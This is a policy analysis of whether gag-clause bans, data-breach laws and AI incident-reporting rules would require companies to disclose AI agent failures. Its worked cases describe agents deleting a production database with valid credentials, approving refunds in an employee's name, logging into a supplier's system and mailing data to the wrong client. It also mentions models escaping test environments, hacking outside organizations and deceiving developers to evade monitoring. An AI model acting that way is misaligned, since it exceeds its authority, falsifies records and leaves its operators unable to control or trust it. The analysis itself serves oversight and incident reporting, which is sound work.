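Bapna, Miller and Ratwani (2023), in *Electronic health record "gag clauses" and the prevalence of screenshots*, tested whether researchers were publishing more of the screenshots that the clauses had restricted. They searched for American journal articles on the usability and safety of health-record software and counted those with a screenshot of a problem. From 2015 to 2019, six of 79 articles had one (7.6%). From 2020 to April 2023, three of 40 did (7.5%). In each period, another eight articles would have benefited from a screenshot but had none (10% of the earlier articles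 and 20% of the later ones).

These numbers are too small to show that the ban failed. Even if the ban had doubled the true rate to 15%, a sample of 40 articles would still contain three or fewer with screenshots about 13% of the time. Some of the later articles may also have been written before the ban, since journals can take many months to publish. Screenshots in journals are also a narrow measure, so the study would not detect it if hospitals were talking to each other or to regulators much more than before. The American Medical Association (2025) also says the ban has had little impact, but it relies on the same study.

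Still, a large and rapid change should have been visible. Bapna and colleagues suggest that authors and publishers may not understand the rule, or may fear retaliation from vendors. Hospitals rely on their vendors for fixes and upgrades, so publishing a screenshot that angers a vendor can be risky even when it is legal. Ratwani had raised the possibility of intimidation before the ban, saying in Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare's EHR Usability Problem* that people could not speak openly "either because of the clauses, or because of intimidation or some other factor".

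ONC accepts complaints from users whose vendors try to restrict what they say. The number of complaints would be an ambiguous measure of the rule's success, because a low number could mean either that vendors comply or that users don't know their rights.

### Trying the rule on AI agents

A similar rule for AI agents would settle some doubts about what vendors' contracts allow. After the hypothetical deletion, the company could name the agent in public without worrying that OpenAI's publicity clause forbade it. It could also share the vendor's private explanation of the bug with a government agency, even if ordinary confidentiality terms might otherwise prevent that.

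The health-record rule protects what people communicate, but it doesn't give them a right to run tests. The shop could publish screenshots of the false refund approvals, but Salesforce's benchmarking ban could still stop it from measuring how often they happen. A rule for agents would need to protect reasonable testing as well. It would also need to define clearly when an agent counts as released. Otherwise, a vendor could sell an agent for years as a "beta" and treat its faults as confidential.

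The rule would do little to get the other two events reported. No gag clause binds the supplier whose system the purchasing agent entered, and the supplier doesn't know what happened anyway. After the misdirected mail, the company's privacy obligations would still limit what it could publish about its customers.

Banning gag clauses would also leave most of the incentives to stay silent unchanged, including all those that kept the shop silent in the earlier worked example. The ban would probably change less for agents than it did for health records, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms are already fairly permissive. It would still be worth having, because it would put little burden on honest vendors and would help customers who already want to warn others.

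### What could replace certification

The harder problem is making vendors comply. Vendors need no federal certification to sell enterprise agents, and no subsidy depends on one. Even in health care, ONC describes its certification program as voluntary, so the program's power depends on how much vendors want the certificate. A final rule of October 2026 removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) lists five conditions for changes, and the communications rule is not among them. But the new rule does eliminate "model cards", which describe the AI tools built into health-record software (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), so hospitals may depend more on each other for information about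 those tools.

Government purchasing is the most obvious substitute. OpenAI and Anthropic already have separate terms for federal buyers, so an agency could refuse to buy an agent unless the vendor lets its customers report misbehavior. The requirement would have to cover the vendor's contracts with all its customers, or it would protect only government users. It would put real pressure on large vendors that want federal contracts, but would have little effect on a small company that sells refund agents to online shops.

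The Institute of Medicine suggested milder measures that could also work for agents. The government could publish a list of vendors whose contracts let customers share safety information, or write model terms for buyers to request. The committee recognized that small organizations often lack the legal expertise to negotiate and may not notice a restriction in the standard terms. A list would help them more than model terms, since they could choose a better vendor without negotiating.

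Congress could also void the clauses directly, without requiring certification, as it did for consumers in the Consumer Review Fairness Act. Extending that law to business customers would cover small vendors as well as those that sell to the government. It would help Congress to know first how common the clauses are. Politico got its contracts from public hospitals, and reporters could similarly request AI agent contracts from cities and state universities.

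## Data-breach law applied to agent failures

A ban on gag clauses would allow companies to talk about agent failures but wouldn't require them to. Data-breach and cybersecurity laws do require companies to report some failures. Legislators wrote most of these laws with hackers and stolen data in mind, so the laws could easily fail to cover an agent that does damage with valid permissions. European law still covers many such accidents, far more than American law does, but neither reliably covers the refunds or the supplier login.

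### Six laws and what triggers them

Every US state has a data-breach law. California passed the first, and GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reproduces the current text of that law's main provision, Civil Code section 1798.82. An SEC rule requires publicly traded companies to disclose serious cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of the public Form 8-K. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will also require reports to the federal government. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, the NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in important industries, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms.

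| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | Does the report become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California 1798.82 | Businesses that operate in California and own or license personal data | An unauthorized person acquires certain personal information | Affected residents, within 30 days; the attorney general gets a sample notice if there are more than 500 | Yes, for breaches above 500 residents |
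| GDPR | Organizations that decide how to use personal data | A security breach that destroys, loses, alters or exposes personal data | The privacy regulator, within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely; the people themselves if the risk is high | Usually not |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Publicly traded companies | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Investors, within four business days of the company deciding that it matters | Yes |
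| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Critical infrastructure companies in 16 sectors | A substantial cyber incident | The federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours | No |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organizations in 18 sectors | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, severe financial loss or considerable damage to others | A national cybersecurity authority: a warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, a final report a month later | Usually not |
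| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major incident involving their computer systems | The financial regulator, within four hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of noticing it | Usually not |

CIRCIA's reporting requirement can't take effect until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) says the final rule could substantially change the law's scope, so any conclusion about CIRCIA is provisional.

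### The four events under each law

The next table assumes that each law applies to the company in question. For DORA, it assumes the same thing happened at a bank.

| Event | California | GDPR | SEC | CIRCIA | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion | No | Yes, if losing the data puts people at risk | Only if it matters to investors | Unclear | Yes, if the disruption is severe | Probably |
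| The refunds | No | Arguable | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possible if the refunds are large |
| The supplier login | No | No | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The misdirected mail | Depends on the data | Yes, unless a risk is unlikely | Only if it matters to investors | Only if substantial | Only if the damage is considerable | Only if major |

The table overstates the laws' reach, because many companies that use agents fall outside most of them. A privately owned American software company with no European customers might be subject only to state law, and would then have no duty to report the deletion to anyone.

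### The deletion

Under the GDPR, the deletion could be a reportable breach even though no data left the company. Article 4(12) defines personal data breaches to include security failures that accidentally destroy personal data. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU privacy regulators, distinguishes breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability in a summary of its guidelines. The deletion is an availability breach if the database held personal data, as most production databases do. If it held only product specifications, the GDPR would not apply.

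The EDPB guidelines require a company to record every breach internally, but under Article 33 it doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. In one of the guidelines' examples, a hospital that can't reach its patients' data might have to cancel operations, which could put lives at risk. In another, a media company can't send its newsletter for several hours, which it probably doesn't need to report.

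Good backups can spare a company from notifying the regulator after a ransomware attack, according to Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines*, which draws on the board's examples. But backups aren't always enough. In another example, described by DataGuidance, an attack made patient data unavailable, and the risk remained high even though the data could be restored from a backup within days. The invented company lost its backups too, so it would struggle to argue that nobody was at risk.

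The PocketOS case would have been closer to the threshold for reporting. If the GDPR had applied, PocketOS would probably have been a "processor", a company that handles data on behalf of others. It would have had to tell the car-rental businesses about the loss without undue delay, and each business would have had 72 hours from learning of the breach to decide whether to notify a regulator. Missing bookings are more serious than a missing newsletter but less serious than a canceled operation, and Railway restored the data in about two days. Some businesses might reasonably have recorded the breach without reporting it.

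NIS2 and DORA do not require an attacker either. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. For cloud providers, the EU's detailed rules treat a complete outage of more than 30 minutes as significant. DORA covers events that a financial firm did not plan. An incident without an attacker is major if it affects critical services and passes at least two of six thresholds. These include more than two hours of downtime for a critical service, more than 10% of its clients affected, and more than €100,000 in costs. A bank that lost its production database would probably pass two of them within hours.

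In California the deletion isn't a breach at all. The state's law covers the "unauthorized acquisition" of data, and nobody acquired anything.

### Whether an agent with valid permissions is "unauthorized"

The American laws all depend on some version of the word "unauthorized", but an agent often has technical permission to do something nobody wanted. Amazon made a similar point about Kiro when it blamed the December outage on an engineer's permissions.

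The clearest answer comes from the SEC, whose rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or information. The SEC (2023) wrote that "an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence", even without confirmed malicious activity, although some companies wanted to exclude accidents. Its example was a company that accidentally exposes its customers' data. The deletion should count as well, even if the agent used a valid token, because the company authorized a configuration fix and not the destruction of its database.

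But a publicly traded company has to disclose an incident only if it is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. A deletion that stopped a company's sales for a week might qualify. The Kiro outage almost certainly would not, because it affected one cost-tracking service in one region of a huge company. So even with its broad definition of an incident, the SEC's rule doesn't require companies to disclose most agent failures.

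CIRCIA instead covers events that jeopardize information or systems "without lawful authority", and it excludes events that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. Congress presumably meant this exclusion for people hired to test a company's defenses, but a company might argue that its agent deleted the database in good faith while carrying out an employee's request. The obvious reply is that the employee didn't ask for the deletion. The final rule could settle the question with one sentence about automated systems.

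A company's lawyers could also cite *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about the main federal hacking law. A police officer with valid access to a license-plate database had searched it for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reason. By the same reasoning, an agent that misuses its own permissions would still be authorized. The argument is weaker for reporting laws, because reading them broadly only produces more reports, while reading the criminal statute in *Van Buren* broadly could have made criminals of millions of ordinary computer users.

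Under California's law, a company probably would not have to notify anybody if its AI agent opened customers' medical files while preparing a sales report and showed them to no one. The duty to notify applies only when an unauthorized "person" acquires personal information, and software isn't a person. The law also exempts good-faith acquisition by "an employee or agent" of the business for the business's purposes, but that exemption probably does not cover software, because legislators meant "agent" in the old legal sense of a person or firm that acts for someone else. If the AI agent sent the files to the wrong client, a person would have acquired them and neither argument would apply.

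The GDPR avoids most of this because it covers accidental as well as unauthorized events, but it still requires a breach of security. According to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*, using data unlawfully is not a breach unless there is also a security incident. An agent that analyzed customers' purchases for a purpose they never agreed to might therefore violate the GDPR without triggering a breach report. But the board's guidelines count internal events that violate security principles, so the same event could be a breach if the agent had far more access than it needed.

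### The refunds

The 300 refunds cost the shop money but didn't expose anyone's data, so California's law does not apply. The SEC's rule covers a series of related occurrences, so the shop could count the refunds as a single event, but 300 refunds would rarely matter to a public company's shareholders. NIS2 might not cover an ordinary online shop, because its online marketplace category is aimed at sites where other traders sell.

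If the false approvals in the log name a real employee, the log contains false information about an identifiable person. The GDPR counts the accidental alteration of personal data as a breach of integrity, and the employee is at risk because they could lose their job over approvals they never gave. A regulator might object that the agent created a false record rather than altering an existing one. The argument for reporting is reasonable, but few companies would think of it, and they would first have to discover that the approvals were false.

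At a bank, the refunds might count as a major incident under DORA. If the bank could not recover the money, they would pass the €100,000 cost threshold at an average of more than about €333 each. The incident would also have to meet a second threshold, possibly the one for data losses, which covers damage to the integrity or authenticity of data that affects a firm's ability to meet regulatory requirements. False approvals in a payment log could well meet it. If the refunds averaged €20, the bank would have to record the incident but probably not report it.

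### The supplier login

None of the six laws covers the supplier login unless the facts are unusually bad. The price list contains no personal data, so California's law and the GDPR don't apply. The other four laws have severity thresholds, and reading one price list causes little disruption or financial loss.

A more basic problem is that these laws mostly require a company to report harm to its own data, systems or services. Here the affected systems belong to the supplier rather than the purchasing company, and the supplier saw only a valid password, so it doesn't know that it has anything to report. Even if the agent had copied more sensitive data, such as the supplier's customer records, the supplier would have had the main duty to notify those customers, and California's deadline would not have started until the supplier discovered the breach or was told about it.

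None of the six laws clearly requires the purchasing company to tell the supplier, so OpenAI had to write its own criteria for notifying the organizations its agents had affected.

### The misdirected mail

The misdirected mail is an easy case under the GDPR. Any information about an identifiable person counts as personal data, so the company must report the mistake unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

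In California, whether the company must notify people depends on what the agent mailed. The law covers a person's name combined with certain sensitive details, such as a Social Security number, medical information, or a card number with its security code. It also covers a username or email address with a password. It does not cover a spreadsheet of names, postal addresses and past orders, so if the agent sent one to the wrong client, the law would not require the company to tell the people in it.

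If the records contain medical information, California is stricter than the GDPR. DWT's *California* notes that the state has no harm threshold, so a company can't avoid sending notices by arguing that the client who received the data by mistake is unlikely to misuse it. If a vendor holds the records for the deployer, it must tell the deployer immediately, and the deployer must notify the customers.

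The misdirected mail differs from the other events most clearly in the kind of harm it caused. Data-breach laws apply when personal data is exposed, whether by an agent or a clerk. They are much less useful when an agent wastes money, damages records or enters someone else's system.

### Near misses

None of the six laws would require a company to report a blocked command to wipe a server. The SEC kept "jeopardizes" in its definition, so an event can count before it does harm, but it must also be material, which excludes nearly all near misses.

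NIS2 comes closest to covering them. It defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not occur. Organizations can voluntarily report near misses to the national authority, but the directive does not reward them for it, and the shop in the earlier worked example preferred silence even when it could report in confidence.

### What the reports would teach other companies

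Even if a company has to report the deletion, the report could be useless to other companies running the same agent, because under the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA it would normally go to a regulator and stay there. CIRCIA reports will also be confidential. National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Sheriffs Continue to Multiply and Crack Down* contrasts this with the SEC's public disclosures and warns that publishing quickly could lead to more class actions.

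Public reports often leave out what another company would need to learn from the failure. The SEC's rule requires a company to describe the material aspects of an incident's nature, scope and timing, as well as its impact (Gerding, 2023, *Cybersecurity Disclosure*). Investors could learn that a database was unavailable for three days and that sales fell, without learning that a coding agent had credentials for the backups. A California notice must list the types of personal information involved and give a general description of the breach, and "We sent an email to the wrong recipient" would probably be enough of a description.

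Even regulators may not find out that an agent was responsible. In November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports. Mascellino says it includes questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and about activity as classified by MITRE ATT&CK, a framework for describing what attackers do. None of those categories fits an agent that deletes a database by mistake while doing a task. A company could describe the agent in its own words, but that would make it harder for CISA to count or connect such cases.

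CISA could easily fix this by adding a question about AI agents. CIRCIA already requires it to publish anonymized findings every quarter once reports start arriving. DORA requires the EU's financial supervisors to publish similar findings every year and to issue warnings. Companies can also protect voluntary reports to CISA from public disclosure under an existing federal program. So other companies can learn from confidential reports, as long as the agency collects the right details and publishes more than broad totals of "system failures". The findings need to be specific enough that a company would know, for example, to check whether its coding agent can delete its backups.

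### What breach laws have achieved

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, is the best-known evidence on state breach laws. States adopted these laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states with and without them. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

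That effect is modest and was hard to detect. An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant reduction. Many victims never complain to the commission, and those who do often can't tell how a thief got their details. The laws may also have had benefits that don't appear in identity-theft figures, such as leading companies to encrypt their data or store less of it.

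The result applies only partly to agents. A breach notice can help because the person who receives it can watch their bank account or freeze their credit. If a company loses its database to an agent failure, its customers can do very little with the news. Other companies using the same agent could act on it, but breach laws don't require anyone to notify them. Breach laws also give companies a reason to improve their security so they can avoid embarrassing disclosures, and that incentive would apply to agents as well.

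Compliance has also been patchy. When the SEC adopted its disclosure rule, it cited evidence of underreporting and figures showing that public companies whose breaches came to light in 2021 took an average of 80 days to disclose them after discovery, with a median of 56. These figures predate the rule's four-day deadline, but state breach laws already applied. The number of breaches that public companies disclosed rose from 28 in 2011 to 188 in 2021, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from better reporting and how much from more attacks.

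In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. To avoid giving notice of the breach, Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept it secret for about a year. In 2018, the company paid $148 million to settle with the states. A jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

Companies can also miss the 72-hour deadline because staff are slow to tell the person responsible for meeting it. In 2020 Ireland's privacy regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a breach late and documenting it poorly. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' private posts public, and the staff handling it had not promptly brought in the company's data protection officer. OpenAI had a similar problem when one team's early warning did not reach the leaders handling a later incident.

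### Whether wider laws would flood regulators

The obvious fix is to widen these laws to cover the refunds and the supplier login. The main objection is that regulators would receive too many reports. Commenters on CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule warned that its definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of minor events, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). A regulator with thousands of reports about mistaken refunds could easily overlook one about an agent breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

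Europe's experience gives the objection some weight. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 GDPR breach notifications a day in the year to January 2025, or more than 130,000 in total. To reduce that number, the European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR's deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. EU governments were still negotiating the text in May 2026. If it passes, the law that fits agent failures best will cover fewer of them. Many companies would no longer have to tell a regulator about a deletion like the invented one, because losing order histories inconveniences customers but seldom puts them at high risk.

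The SEC faced a similar complaint about overreporting and replied that its definition of an incident could be broad because companies would have to disclose only material incidents. A severity threshold does limit the number of reports, but for agents it also excludes the near misses and small failures that could warn other companies before something worse happens.

A better reply is to separate record-keeping from reporting. The GDPR already requires companies to document every breach, including those too minor to report, and regulators can ask to see the records. DORA has a similar rule for incidents at financial firms. Legislators could require deployers to record significant agent misbehavior in the same way, and to report it immediately only when it causes serious harm or affects another organization's systems. The last condition would cover the supplier login, if the purchasing company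 noticed it. Regulators could then sample the records of minor events rather than read them all.

This would cost companies money, since many in EMA's survey lacked complete records of their agents' actions and would have to improve their logs first. They need those logs anyway to find out what their agents are doing. Simply extending a law like California's would be a worse use of the money, because companies would have to send letters about the deletion to thousands of customers who can't do anything about it, but not to other companies whose agents have the same access.

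## AI incident laws and the companies they leave out

Legislators have also started to write reporting rules specifically for AI. California already requires some AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act includes a similar duty, and three US federal agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026. These rules can apply even when no data is stolen, so they could cover an agent that deletes a database using valid permissions. But the binding ones mostly apply to companies that train powerful models or supply AI for sensitive uses, so an ordinary shop or software company that runs an agent will rarely have to report an incident.

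### What the state laws count as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
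- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model kills or injures someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the deception category can apply when nobody has suffered harm, and it still requires a link to catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers single incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

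An agent that ignores its user's instructions and deletes a database might well be evading the user's control. But to qualify, the deletion would have to cause over $1 billion in damage, not counting any fall in the company's share value.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, a few months later. The table compares the three laws. The Illinois details come from BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, and Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

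| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
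| First yearly report by the state | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

In California and New York, a developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million in California. New York has the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states limit these penalties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't. For any company that could owe it, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

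### What other companies would learn

California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so the reports will stay confidential. Illinois also exempts certain information, according to BillTrack50. The California Legislature reasoned that the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. California's emergency office can pass a report to the governor, legislators, state agencies or the federal government, but SB 53 has no procedure for warning other companies.

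Starting in 2027, however, California's emergency office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not expressly tell the office to publish this report. But the public should be able to get it, because the exemption from public-records requests covers incident reports, risk assessments and employees' reports, and does not mention the yearly report.

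The office may not publish much detail. There are so few frontier developers that almost any detail could identify the company, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The original reports may also lack detail. California requires the office's reporting system to collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York's list is identical, and so is Illinois's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer could provide all of this without mentioning what credentials an agent had.

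### How the state laws treat a company running an agent

Under SB 53, a company that buys an agent is not a frontier developer. Fine-tuning someone else's model probably doesn't make it one either, because the law counts only companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, the required amount of computing power. If the invented online shop had a failure large enough to qualify, the developer of the underlying model would have to report it.

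A developer might never hear about an agent failure at a customer, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires the customer to tell the developer. Under OpenAI's zero-retention arrangement, OpenAI might receive only the category and severity of an alert. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so it may never begin if the developer can't see what happened at the customer.

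The shop could file a report voluntarily, since both states must also accept reports from the public. But California's office has to review only the reports that developers file and can choose whether to review the others. New York's legislature also preserved large developers' right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A developer could use that argument against a deployer that gave its agent too much access.

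These laws don't clearly cover even the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody reported a death, an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI would have had to decide whether its agents deceived the company by using an unauthorized message board, and whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that would rather not report could answer no to either question in good faith. Tyler Johnston is therefore mostly right that existing transparency laws would not cover such events, although a stricter reading of the deception category could require companies to report them.

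California's legislators deliberately kept the law's scope narrow so they could track serious risks from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. They acknowledged that less advanced models might need additional legislation later. An emergency office could do little with a report of a smaller failure, such as 300 mistaken refunds.

A law meant to prevent catastrophes also needs early warnings, and California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out nearly all of them. The same flaw, such as a credential that gives an agent too much access, might lose one company a week of bookings and shut down a hospital elsewhere. Beginning in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. It isn't required to consider changing the definition of a critical safety incident or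 making deployers report.

### The EU's duties for providers and deployers

The EU AI Act requires both developers and deployers to report some incidents. Most of these duties apply only to systems that the act classifies as high-risk. Under Article 73, the provider of such a system must report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

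Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its consequences. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident to report it, but only 10 days if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. One injured person can be enough to require a report, which is a far lower threshold than California's $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties, but Article 73 still excludes near misses.

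Article 26(5) is more useful for learning from failures, because it creates a duty for the deployer, the company running the system. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A deployer that has reason to think the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must also warn the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. This second duty applies even if no harm has occurred, so it could cover some near misses. It would also help providers notice the same fault at several customers.

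But most business agents fall outside these rules. Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that fixes code, pays refunds, buys supplies or sends mail would not normally count as high-risk.

An agent that ranks job applicants would fall under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents. A company that builds such an agent for its own use, on a platform such as Copilot Studio, might count as the provider and have to file the reports itself.

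### What the EU postponed

Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have delayed the high-risk requirements in Chapter III of the act, which give the article most of its effect. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that these requirements now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I.

The deployer's duty in Article 26(5) is part of Chapter III, so it does not apply yet either. The rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter, so a provider could argue that Article 73 does not yet apply to any system. Article 73 is in force, but it probably has little practical effect for now.

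The delay also postpones Chapter III's requirement that companies keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the logging provisions do not specify how to record an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory or tasks delegated between agents. They also warn that six months may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually. A company could keep every required log and still be unable to explain how an agent approved something in an employee's name.

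Under another amendment, a company that makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it reports to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. Anthropic would report a serious incident involving its own high-risk product built on Claude to the AI Office, while another vendor with a high-risk product built on Claude would report to a national authority. If the model caused failures in both products, the authorities would have to compare their reports to notice the shared cause.

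The duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models remain in force, including the duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Pustozerova and colleagues consider its Commitment 9 the most detailed practical guidance on incident reporting in the EU. Developers that sign the code agree to make an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, and that category comes closer to the Hugging Face break-in than anything in the state laws.

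The developers also agree to tell companies that use their models how to report incidents to them. The shop could then warn the developer, but the code doesn't require it to.

### The federal practices for "super intelligence"

The broadest definition of an AI incident comes from a voluntary document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA released it on October 16, 2026, and it lists ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write "AI". This is the current US administration's preferred term, and it doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people.

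The agencies were responding to AI models' escapes from test environments over the summer. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had said their models got out and hacked real organizations or websites.

The agencies call the main type of event an "SI control incident". It occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit, so deleting a company's database can count even if no written rule forbids it. The event does not have to involve a data breach or affect anyone outside the company. The agencies' examples include unauthorized financial transactions and unauthorized communications with outsiders. They also define a near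 miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

Cybersecurity laws usually define an incident by the system or data harmed, which can leave out the company whose system caused it. NIST, NSA and CISA start from the system that caused the event, so a company whose agent breaks into a supplier's system has a control incident of its own, even if its own data and systems are unharmed.

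The definition excludes one kind of agent misbehavior, actions directed by an attacker. If hidden instructions in an email make an agent send out customer records, the agencies treat the agent as having followed instructions. This is a sensible way to separate AI failures from ordinary cyberattacks. But a company may need a long investigation to learn whether an attacker was involved, and it should not have to finish it before warning the people affected.

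The last three practices, which cover reporting, are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which would help a supplier that noticed a strange login. They advise each organization to set its own severity criteria and list common severity scores as future work, so two companies could currently treat the same failure very differently.

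### Whether the federal practices reach deployers

The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies add that the practices "may also apply to deployers". In its press release, the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organization using SI to adopt them.

Some of the advice suits almost any deployer. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access their tasks require, assuming that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes, and preparing a way to stop them quickly. PocketOS might have kept its database if its agent had not been able to find a token with such wide access. Other practices, such as preventing agents from copying model weights, are of little use to a company that has no weights.

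It is also unsettled who is responsible for what when an AI incident occurs. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, which more than 400 people attended. When NIST announced the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), in November, it still listed information sharing and the roles of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticizes the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is persuasive because the practices are voluntary. A company that follows them would tell the supplier about the login, but the supplier has no right to be told and no way to find out if a company has ignored them.

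Voluntary guidance can still have legal consequences. A large customer could write the practices into its contracts, or a court could treat them as evidence of what a careful company does. SB 53 might also make federal guidance binding, though only on developers. It lets California designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules if the document's requirements are at least equivalent and it is meant to address catastrophic risk. A developer that chose this option would then violate state law if it didn't follow the federal guidance. The October practices may not qualify, because they were written for a much wider range of incidents.

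### The four events under the AI rules

The table below assumes that the agents are not used for a high-risk purpose in the EU and that the company has chosen to follow the federal practices.

| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion | No | No | Yes |
| The refunds | No | No | Yes |
| The supplier login | No | No | Yes |
| The misdirected mail | No | No | Probably |

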